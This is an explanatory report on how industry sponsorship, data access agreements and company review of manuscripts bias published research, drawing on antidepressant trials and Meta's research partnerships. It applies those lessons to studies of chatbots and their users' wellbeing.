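*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) provides the clearest evidence on selective publication. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It must also specify the methods in advance and later submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

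| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In the 11 trials where the article conflicted with the FDA's account, the drug had failed on the main outcome the researchers had specified in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable secondary result.

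Selective publication and reporting made the antidepressants look more effective than they were. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The average for the published trials alone was 0.37 in the FDA's data. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and how articles reported the published trials accounts for about 0.04. The antidepressants still beat placebo in the full data, but the exaggeration matters to a patient weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

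Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them. In some trials, the contract also gives the sponsor a say over publication. Oostrom's data suggest that sponsors are responsible. Weak results were only slightly less likely to be published than strong ones when a drug had no sponsor involved, but the difference was much larger for sponsored drugs.

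Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as such. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared with their disappointing results plainly reported. The equivalent figure for the older drugs was 11%. (The follow-up counts four such trials out of 37, where the table above has three out of 36.)

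The improvement was uneven. One of the drugs, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones, and only the positive ones appeared in journals. For the two newest drugs, every trial was published in agreement with the FDA's judgment. Overall, the journals inflated the average effect from 0.24 to 0.29. This is half the earlier inflation in absolute terms, but the drugs' measured effect was also smaller, so the proportional inflation fell only from 32% to about 21%. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Because there were only four drugs, one company's publication habits can change the overall result.

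### Have the reforms worked?

The rules for drug trials changed between the two groups of antidepressants. Trial registration means preregistering a trial in a public database, which also lets others see if its results never appear. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in time, and a 2007 US law required researchers to register many trials and report their results.

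In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 later trials (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

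Registration is a plausible cause because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have looked like successes.

But Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show causation. Registration began for all the trials at the same point, around 2000, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Registration can't have shaped most of the later trials from the start, because 18 of the 25 began receiving funding before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller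 Trials* counted 120 very large trials, of which only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

The study also provides little evidence about sponsors. Its trials were publicly funded, and although 23 of the later 25 had some industry money or donated drugs, researchers often hadn't disclosed such support before 2000. Oostrom offers more direct evidence, finding that the sponsorship effect was smaller after journals began requiring registration in 2005, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. But norms about openness were changing at the same time, so this doesn't isolate the effect of registration either.

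Compliance with the reporting law is poor. Companies and researchers generally have a year after a trial's main data collection ends to submit results. The FDA (2026) announced that it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not cleared a quality check. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports the agency's estimate that 29.6% of the studies covered by the law had not met the requirement. Citeline, a company that sells clinical trial data, notes that some of the messages were about trials with valid reasons for delay, so some recipients may have done nothing wrong.

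Weak enforcement probably contributes. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the 2022 antidepressant paper describes over $5 billion in potential fines that the government had not collected. In its 2026 letters, the FDA again asked for voluntary compliance.

Companies also seem less likely to publish the results of safety studies than those of efficacy trials. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, described a study of trials that regulators had required after a drug's approval. Companies had published the results of 94.4% of the completed efficacy trials and 75% of the safety studies.

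Two further reforms deal with who analyses the data. Some journals have asked for an academic statistician to analyse company-funded trials independently. The Yale Open Data Access project lets outside researchers apply to re-analyse participating companies' trial data. Yale's team reviews the applications, so the companies don't choose who re-analyses their data.

It is hard to say how much either reform reduces bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* offers indirect evidence from 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.7% of trials that only industry analysts had analysed and in 87.4% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the most cited trials probably include more than their share of successes. Researchers had shared the data in only five of the 409 trials, far too few to show whether open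 data made a difference.

Disclosure rules are easier to apply. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the main guideline for reporting randomized trials, recommends describing each funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. The paper on OpenAI and MIT's trial has no funding statement, so it does not meet this standard.

### How far does the comparison with chatbots hold?

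Sponsors can bias AI research in much the same ways as drug research, because those ways depend on who makes the choices in a study and hardly at all on the product. The measured size of the bias in drug research is much harder to apply to AI. Using Cochrane's figure of 1.27 to discount every OpenAI or Anthropic study would be a mistake, because it is an average over thousands of drug and device studies, while the major company studies of chatbot users are few and include several findings that their companies can't have welcomed.

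Drug regulation also made the antidepressant research possible. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials because companies had to give the FDA a full list of trials before they could sell the drugs. General-purpose chatbots go through no comparable approval process, so no regulator holds a list of developers' studies of their users' wellbeing, and outsiders have no way to find out how many went unpublished.

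The approval process also forces drug companies to run trials. A chatbot developer can sell its product for years without studying its psychological effects, as OpenAI did with emotional attachment. Registration and reporting rules expose companies' unpublished studies, but they don't help with questions nobody has studied.

Experiments are also much cheaper for a chatbot company than for a drug company. Oostrom estimates that a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. Such a trial also involves hospitals, ethics boards and hundreds of patients, any of whom may notice if the results never appear. A chatbot developer can test a new memory setting with only a software change, so it could run 20 versions of the test and publish one.

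Chatbots change too often for Oostrom's method to work well. Prozac is the same molecule in a trial from 1990 and a trial from 2010, so she could compare trials of it that had different funders. By the time an independent team has repeated a developer's trial, the developer may have replaced the model. If the results differ, the difference could come from the funder or the model.

The largest difference between drug trials and research on AI's psychological effects is the result the company hopes for. Most drug trials aim to show a benefit, so a small or poorly run trial risks a null result that the sponsor does not want. When a study tests whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent, the company hopes for a null result, which is more likely if the trial is short, has few participants or measures dependence badly. Medicine's main remedy, making sure that null results are published,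 does not prevent this, because a developer could register a trial that is too small to detect harm, follow the plan exactly and publish every result.

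## How do data access agreements limit what can be found?

A study can also miss harm because of the data researchers receive, which the data access agreement largely determines before the study begins. Social media companies have shared data with outsiders for longer than AI developers have. Meta publishes several of its terms, so they are a good guide to what a chatbot researcher might have to accept.

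### The parts of an agreement

Data access agreements have no standard form. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a data privacy non-profit, reported that Meta uses several kinds, depending on the partnership. But the agreements tend to cover the same subjects, and nearly every clause has a legitimate purpose.

| Clause | Legitimate purpose | Error or bias it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible researchers | Keeps out commercial users and people who can't protect the data | Journalists, critics and small institutions may be missing from the field |
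| Permitted questions | Holds researchers to what users agreed to | Nobody studies the product's design as a cause of harm |
| Data fields | Protects privacy and trade secrets | Researchers study time spent because they can't see what users saw |
| Sampling | Leaves out rare cases that could identify someone | The missing people or posts may differ from the rest |
| Added noise | Hides any one person's actions | Real relationships look weaker, and small groups disappear |
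| Deletion duties | Respects users who remove their data | Harmful material drops out of the record |
| Place of analysis | Prevents leaks | Outsiders can't easily check the work |
| Confidentiality | Protects trade secrets and security | Researchers may be unable to explain an odd result |
| Termination | Lets the company cut off someone who misuses data | Long studies may end early, and researchers may avoid giving offence |
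| Liability | Makes careless researchers answer for breaches | Poorer or more cautious universities stay away |

Meta's *Research Tools Terms and Conditions* (2025) govern access to its library of public posts, among other things. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" which purposes to approve, and researchers must tell the company if their topic changes. These rules would stop someone approved to study flu rumours from profiling activists instead, but they also mean that a researcher who finds signs of harm while studying something else has to tell the company before pursuing them.

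Meta's data access agreement treats anything "concerning or related to Meta's products" as confidential. On a plain reading, a researcher who learned from a Meta engineer that a software change had caused a sudden jump in the data might not be allowed to publish that. Researchers also need Meta's permission to combine its data with other data. This protects privacy, because combining two datasets can identify people whom neither dataset identifies alone. But without permission, researchers can't compare Meta's figures with an independent source, which is the obvious way to catch a mistake.

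Meta may end the agreement "at any time and for any or no reason", and researchers must delete the data whenever it asks. They own their results and may publish them, but a researcher who has lost the data can't answer a critic who wants the analysis done differently. The terms cap most damages at $1 million or the amount Meta has paid the institution, whichever is greater. The cap does not cover breaches of data protection or confidentiality, which a university is most likely to worry about. Meta supplies the data "as-is" and does not promise they are accurate.

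### Social Science One

In 2018, Facebook was in trouble because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Gary King, a political scientist, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, proposed a way for academics to use Facebook's data without Facebook controlling their work. Their organisation, Social Science One, would act as an intermediary. Facebook would supply records of how web links spread on its platform, and eight philanthropic organisations would pay for research on elections and democracy using those records. According to Social Science Space's *SSRC Offers Social Media and Democracy Research Grants* (2018), the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit, would run the peer review, ethics review and grants independently of the company.

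The programme's first grants went to more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions, according to *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Schrage and Nayak, 2019). By August 2019 the programme had selected 83 scholars, but they could use only part of the data Facebook had promised, and some could not complete their research. The funders recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the rest by 30 September, according to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019). The council still paid existing researchers their grants in full.

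By then Facebook had produced a smaller dataset, which Social Science One described as covering about 32 million links, with variables on how often people had shared them publicly. The funders did not think this was enough. In October the Hewlett Foundation (2019) announced that the funders would not extend their support, and the original project wound down at the end of the year.

The main dataset, covering 38 million links, arrived in February 2020. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. The greatest barrier was how Facebook interpreted European privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Facebook sometimes argued that these rules barred researchers from analysing individuals' data, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed,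 but acknowledged that Facebook had just had to pay a $5 billion fine.

Facebook (2020) said it had put more than $11 million and more than 20 full-time staff into the work, which suggests a sincere effort. Legal caution and unprepared systems seem to explain most of the delay, and a well-meaning AI developer could easily run into both. The delay does much the same harm to a doctoral student with a three-year grant, whatever the reason for it.

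### How privacy protection changed the data

The two sides settled on *differential privacy*, a set of methods that add random noise to data so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in them. Suppose a dataset gives the number of young women in one country who clicked on a link, and a computer adds a random number, usually between −100 and 100, before anyone sees the figure. One woman's click changes the count by one, so the noise hides it. The noise makes almost no difference to researchers if the true count is 50,000, but a true count of 20 might appear as 110 or −60.

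Noise also makes relationships look weaker than they are. If half of the variation in a measure of exposure is noise, a simple analysis will show only half of exposure's true effect. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much noise the company added, and King and his collaborators released software to do this. But the corrected estimates are less certain, and King and Persily accept that small groups remain obscured. That would be a serious loss in chatbot research, because OpenAI found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated among a small share of heavy users.

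The dataset also left out any link that people had publicly shared 100 times or fewer, which inflated fake news's share of clicks. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) show this in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. In December 2018, fake news accounted for about 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in a representative sample of internet users, but 10% in the research dataset. Fake news was more likely than other links to be shared publicly, so more of it passed the threshold.

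A fixed threshold can even create a trend. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examines an apparent surge in early 2020 that looked like an effect of Covid-19. Most of it was the end of a rise that had begun in mid-2019, which the paper traces to the threshold interacting with changes in how Facebook ranked posts. Anyone who compared the months before and after the pandemic began would have wrongly attributed the surge to the pandemic.

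### The missing half

In September 2021, Facebook admitted a much larger error. The US data it had given researchers included only people who had engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their politics, about half of its US users. Researchers had by then been using the data for about two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). The company blamed a "technical error".

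Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* telling readers that it described only half of US users. The error affected Allen and colleagues' results less. When they repeated their analysis with corrected data, the share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, still about three times the figure in the representative sample. The missing users clicked on fake news much less than those included, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. This is some evidence against deliberate deception.

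Nobody noticed the missing users sooner because the data contained only totals for each link, so researchers had no list of users to count. Losing half the audience would lower the totals without making any of them look impossible. Researchers asked for basic summary statistics, which might have revealed something odd, but Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* cited differential privacy as the obstacle. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that there was no other source to check the figures against.

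In August 2021, Facebook released information about its most popular posts. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that it did not match the data the company had provided to researchers, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Without that release, the error in the research data might have lasted for years.

Social Science One otherwise protected its researchers well. King and Persily say that Facebook kept its promise to let them choose the researchers and to claim no right to approve findings. But the error occurred when Facebook's staff extracted the records, before the researchers received them, and no outsider could inspect that step. Peer reviewers could not have caught the error because they saw even less than the researchers did.

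### The Instagram pilot

Meta's next experiment is closer to the subject of chatbots and wellbeing. It was a pilot with the Center for Open Science (COS), a non-profit that promotes transparent research, to share Instagram data for studies of teenagers and young adults. Meta announced it in January 2024 (Association of Population Centers, *RFP for Instagram Data Access Pilot*, 2024). Researchers would recruit and survey their own participants, and Meta would add the Instagram records of those who agreed.

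The pilot uses *registered reports*, articles that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before anyone knows the results. An academic board chooses the studies, with a lottery if too many good proposals come in. Meta gave COS a grant under an agreement with confidentiality provisions, but it pays neither the board nor the researchers. Meta also had to answer requests for data without knowing who had made them or what the researchers hoped to test. These protections are stronger than any that OpenAI and MIT described for their joint study.

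Data access agreements can limit which questions researchers may study. The Center for Open Science (COS) *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being* (2024) allows studies that compare Instagram with other influences on teenagers, compare countries or social groups, or explain why links between Instagram and wellbeing appear. As an example of an explanation, it suggests that people's existing beliefs about social media might influence the results. That is reasonable to study, but the list does not explicitly include tests of whether a feature of Instagram causes harm. The eligibility rules also treat "ideological, professional or non-profit memberships" that may bias a researcher as conflicts of interest. COS, not Meta, applies this rule, but a strict reading could exclude people who campaign for children's safety online.

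According to Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026), researchers can see when a participant opened the app, viewed a post, liked something or sent a message, along with follower counts and some settings. They cannot see the words or images in posts, comments and messages, the content of adverts, or any "inferred metrics", which presumably include labels that Meta's systems attach to users or posts.

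Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that this removes the most plausible source of harm. They cite Meta's internal finding that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. If two girls each viewed 1,000 posts in a week at those rates, one would see 105 such posts and the other 33, but their records in the pilot could be identical. A study using those records might find that time on Instagram has little to do with mood, which could be correct, but miss the effect of the posts.

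The Center for Open Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two reasons Meta gave for excluding some types of data: the privacy of participants and other users, and feasibility. Privacy is a good reason to withhold private messages, because the people who wrote them haven't consented. It is a weaker reason to withhold public posts, and weaker still for a count of how many posts about dieting a consenting participant saw, which would reveal nothing about who wrote them. Researchers could ask for additional data, but not for the excluded types. Keeping Meta blind to the proposals doesn't remove these limits, because Meta drew up the exclusions before it received any requests. Researchers can still ask participants what they saw, but few people who have seen a thousand posts can remember them all.

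Other details could bias the results in ways that are easy to overlook:

- Each authorisation covers at most 30 days, and researchers must contact participants again for more. A habit that builds over a year is hard to follow this way.
- Meta drops accounts and posts that participants delete before it delivers the data, which it aims to do about 45 days after collection ends. A teenager who quits Instagram in distress could therefore vanish from a study of distress.
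- On iPhones, Meta counts a feed post behind a warning screen as viewed only if the user uncovers it. On Android it counts the post either way, so identical behaviour produces different records.

Meta discloses all of this in the guide, and it added a variable showing which kind of device recorded each view. Facebook's link data would have been much safer to use if the company had documented it this openly.

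After publication, COS can approve up to three attempts to reproduce each study. These attempts must use the same data to answer the same questions, so they would catch a mistake in a researcher's code but miss another extraction error like the one in 2021. However, because researchers in the pilot know their participants, they could check for such errors in a new way, by asking some participants to download their own Instagram records and comparing these with what Meta supplied.

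COS expected to select five to seven proposals, and Meta's information for participants names four research teams. One is studying whether beliefs about social media addiction alter the link between Instagram use and wellbeing, and another is studying whether sensitivity to social media rewards is a risk factor for depression. The final reports were originally due by the end of 2025. Meta was still revising the data guide in June 2026, and none of the teams appears to have published results by early December.

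### Access that can disappear

Much social media research did not need a special partnership with a company. Researchers used an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another, or a tool such as CrowdTangle, which tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Companies cut back this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 and now directs researchers to its library of public posts, under the terms described above. X, formerly Twitter, ended affordable access for academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

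Closing an interface stops new projects and prevents other researchers from repeating old studies with fresh data. A series of measurements that began before a product change may also end just when it becomes useful. Anyone who relies on access has a reason to keep the company happy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers may hesitate to publish work using data they collected without permission, for fear of losing access to the data they are permitted to use.

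API terms also typically require researchers to delete anything that has been removed from the platform. This rightly protects people who take down an embarrassing post, but it also erases the material that moderators remove because it is harmful. Suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 posts promote self-harm, and the platform removes 60% of these and 1% of everything else. Researchers who comply will have 800 such posts left among 97,820, and will report a rate of 0.8% when the true rate was 2%. If moderators start removing 80%, the reported rate will fall to 0.4%, even if just as many teenagers saw the posts before they came down.

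Data can become outdated even when researchers still have access to them. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* still offers the Facebook link data, but they stop in October 2022. According to Meta's *Policy guide*, researchers may not pass the data on, so a journal that wants to verify a paper based on them must apply for access itself.

### What AI developers allow

AI developers' public terms for using their chatbots differ from agreements to share users' records. In 2025, OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of what ChatGPT wrote for them but barred them from extracting it automatically or using it to build competing models. A user can therefore give a researcher a conversation, but a researcher who wants to send thousands of scripted messages generally has to use the API instead of the consumer app.

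OpenAI and Anthropic also ran programmes that gave outside researchers free use of their models. These programmes help researchers study what a chatbot says to an imaginary person in crisis, but they don't provide records of what happened to real people in crisis.

When researchers get company data through a private agreement, its terms may never become public. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab do not appear to have released the agreement behind their joint work, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI could end the project early or what the researchers had to keep confidential. By contrast, the Center for Open Science has posted the template of the contract that researchers must sign to use Meta's Instagram data, so anyone can read it before deciding how far to trust the results (Center for Open Science's *How to Submit*).

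If an AI developer copied the Instagram pilot's list of data, researchers would lack most of the information that matters. They would know that someone talked to a chatbot for 40 minutes at two in the morning, but not whether the conversation was about a spreadsheet or suicide. Without the text or a classifier's labels, they could do little more than relate hours of use to loneliness. Users who regret confiding in a chatbot may delete the conversation, so a rule that drops deleted chats could remove some of the chats that show the most distress.

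The privacy argument for withholding content is, in one respect, weaker for chatbots than for Instagram. An Instagram feed consists of other people's posts, whereas most chatbot conversations have only one human participant, who can consent to sharing them. Users do write about their partners, parents and friends, sometimes in painful detail, so a developer would still have good reason to keep the text in a secure research environment, but less reason to refuse to share it at all.

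## What happens when a company can review or withhold results?

Researchers who use a company's data may need the company's agreement to publish what they find. The contract may let the company check a manuscript for private data, comment on it, delay it or block it. A clause that mentions only "review" can leave unclear which of these the company may do.

### Four powers over a manuscript

Suppose a university team finds that a chatbot's memory feature makes lonely users more dependent. The developer reads the draft and sees that a quoted message about a divorce and a job in a small town would identify the person who wrote it. Removing the quotation protects the user without changing the finding. The privacy check becomes a problem if the contract also lets the company remove whatever it considers confidential. Under a definition as wide as Meta's, the developer could remove any mention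 of the software update that came before the rise in dependence, and readers wouldn't know what had changed.

A company's comments on a draft often improve the paper, because its engineers know things about the data that outsiders can't. One of them might have noticed that Facebook's link data left out half of its US users. But researchers who hope to get more data next year may also accept changes they aren't required to make. For example, "memory increased dependence" might become "memory was associated with a modest rise in reliance", and the abstract might be changed to open with a benefit. The numbers in the tables would stay the same, but few people outside the field read the tables.

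A short delay gives a company time to apply for a patent or fix a security flaw before publication. In chatbot research, a long delay can make a result useless. If the paper comes out 18 months late, the developer will probably have replaced the model and can say the finding concerns a product it no longer sells.

There seems to be no good reason to let a company block publication. If a manuscript contains private data, the company can ask the researchers to remove them, and if it contains a mistake, the company can publish a reply. The public gains nothing from a veto, though a company may feel entitled to one, and is able to get it, because it paid for the work or owns the data.

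### What trial contracts allow

Few contracts between AI developers and academics are public, so the best evidence on how often companies can review or withhold results comes from drug trials. In *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other constraints, and none of the published articles mentioned any of these constraints. The protocols also gave sponsors many ways to delay publication, such as demanding new analyses when the sponsor's own disagreed with the researchers', saying they couldn't afford the analyses, or making everyone wait for a patent.

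Gøtzsche and colleagues concluded that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials. This counts owning the data as a power to block publication, which is reasonable, although it isn't the same as a clause forbidding publication. The sample can't show how often sponsors used this power, because the researchers included only trials that had led to a published article. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post on the study, describes this restriction and gives the researchers' figures for a second set of 44 protocols, from 2004. The sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 61% of these protocols, and 32% had other constraints.

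A Danish drug industry body publicly attacked the integrity of the study's researchers and then formally accused them of scientific misconduct, according to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009). However, later studies have found similar clauses, and the largest of these studies came from a different team.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of the 456 (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. The team had meant to count the two rights separately but merged them because the protocols' wording was so ambiguous, so the 86% figure doesn't show how many companies could block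 publication. The ambiguity also matters because researchers who sign such a contract may not know whether the company can stop them from publishing until they have a result it dislikes.

Readers seldom learn about these clauses. Of the trials whose agreement Kasenda and colleagues could see, 268 were published in a journal, and 197 of those articles (74%) didn't mention the agreement. In another 25 articles, the authors suggested that they had faced no constraints, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained some. Trials with constraints were less likely to be published in a journal (61% against 72%), but only 39 trials had no constraints, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The team also didn't ask investigators whether a company had ever used its rights.

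Some limits on publication are fair. A hospital taking part in a large trial should usually wait for the main results before publishing its own portion. A pending patent can justify a delay for a limited time, but not withholding a result permanently. Universities can refuse to give sponsors a veto. In a 2004 survey by Mello and colleagues, about 85% of 107 US medical schools said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish.

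Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, distinguished the company's powers more clearly. They used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. One trial could have clauses granting several of these powers.

| What the sponsor could do | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
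| Review manuscripts or presentations | 30 | 71% |
| Comment, with no duty on researchers to comply | 14 | 33% |
| Comment, with a duty on researchers to comply | 13 | 31% |
| Delay publication | 21 | 50% |
| Bar publication for a set period | 22 | 52% |

If researchers must comply with a sponsor's comments, the sponsor has something close to a veto, because it can ask them to remove a result. Explicit constraints applied in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten where a non-commercial body was the main sponsor and a company helped with money, staff or supplies. None of the patient consent forms mentioned these constraints.

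*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the lead academic author on each of 200 recent trials published in leading medical journals and fully funded by industry. Eighty replied. Only three (4%) said that the funder had delayed publication. Nine (11%) reported disagreements, mostly minor ones about design or reporting, and one of them described the funder's response as "Want to postpone and change the wording". Sixty-seven (84%) were still working with the funder or said they would do so again.

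Most of these collaborations seem to have gone well. But the survey covered only trials already published in leading journals, so it could not have included an academic whose results a sponsor had suppressed. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to how often companies stop or delay research. In addition, 60% of the authors didn't respond to the survey.

### How honest studies can add up to a wrong answer

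Suppose a chatbot feature truly harms users by 0.10 standard deviations, and many teams study it. Each study has a *standard error* of 0.05, meaning chance typically moves its estimate about that far from the truth. A study needs roughly 1,600 people, split equally into two groups, to be that precise. The estimates will form a bell curve centred on 0.10, with about two-thirds between 0.05 and 0.15.

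By the usual standard, an estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means a harm above 0.098. The true effect lies just above that line, so about 52% of the studies will find a significant harm. If the companies block all of those, the remaining 48% will all come from the part of the curve below 0.098. Statisticians call a bell curve with one end cut off a *truncated normal distribution*, and its average is

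*μ* − *σ* × *φ*(*a*) / *Φ*(*a*).

Here *μ* is the true effect, *σ* is the standard error, and *a* is the distance from the true effect to the cut-off, in standard errors. *φ*(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and *Φ*(*a*) is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point. *a* is (0.098 − 0.10) / 0.05, or −0.04, which gives a height of 0.399 and a share of 0.484. The average published effect is therefore 0.10 − 0.05 × (0.399 / 0.484), or about 0.059.

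The harm now looks about 41% smaller than it is, and no published study finds a statistically significant effect. Yet each was conducted honestly. Rerunning the code on the original data would give the same results, and checking the preregistrations would confirm that each team had followed its plan. Pooling the studies wouldn't solve the problem either. A meta-analysis of ten of them would typically give an effect of 0.059, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.09, so it would detect a harm but wrongly rule out its true size.

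Better studies fare worse under this rule.

| People in each study | Standard error | Share blocked | Average effect in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.070 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.034 |

If a company withheld studies that found a real harm, a study of 10,000 people would almost never be published, because it would nearly always detect the harm. The published studies would mostly be small ones, which the company could fairly call inconclusive.

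No real company is likely to be this thorough. If companies blocked only half of the significant results from the 1,600-person studies, the published average would be about 0.087, which is much less misleading. Delaying a result has the same effect as blocking it until the result is published, so a regulator who has to decide before then would see the same distorted average.

### Research that companies kept to themselves

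Company employees have less freedom to publish than the academics in these trials. Scientists at technology companies are generally bound by non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, so their employers can block publication of any finding. The public learns about unpublished internal studies mainly through leaks and lawsuits. The studies revealed this way are also a biased sample, because people have little reason to leak a study that makes the company look good.

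In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that included research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 other problems, such as loneliness, more of the girls who struggled with them thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The correction about who was counted is important, and the girls' opinions are weak evidence of what caused their problems. Facebook could have published the research with both caveats before Haugen leaked it.

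Project Mercury, an internal Meta study from around 2020, is more relevant to chatbots because it was an experiment. Lawyers for US school districts suing Meta described it in a brief that became public in November 2025. They alleged that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the work without publishing it. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped because the study's method was flawed.

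The method may well have been flawed. People in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants in a trial with the same weakness, but they published it, so readers can decide how much the weakness matters.

In 2025, four current or former Meta employees gave the US Congress documents about virtual reality. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees alleged that Meta hid research on risks to children, deleted or edited evidence, and had its lawyers advise researchers not to collect sensitive data on children using its headsets. Meta said any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. That could be true, since US law restricts what companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Protecting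 privacy would explain deleting a child's data, but not advising researchers to avoid finding out how many children were at risk.

In late 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over documents that the company said were protected by attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice secret. The District of Columbia had sought them for its lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers. Williams applied the *crime-fraud exception*, which lifts the secrecy when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. She wrote that Meta's lawyers had "explicitly advised" researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

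The ruling rests on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe something. Williams did not find that Meta had committed fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if that is true, lawyers could still have had findings reworded or studies narrowed.

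Judges have also disagreed about the exception. In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to apply it to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District's appeals court let Williams's ruling stand. The court held only that the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber (2026), a business group that filed a brief supporting Meta.

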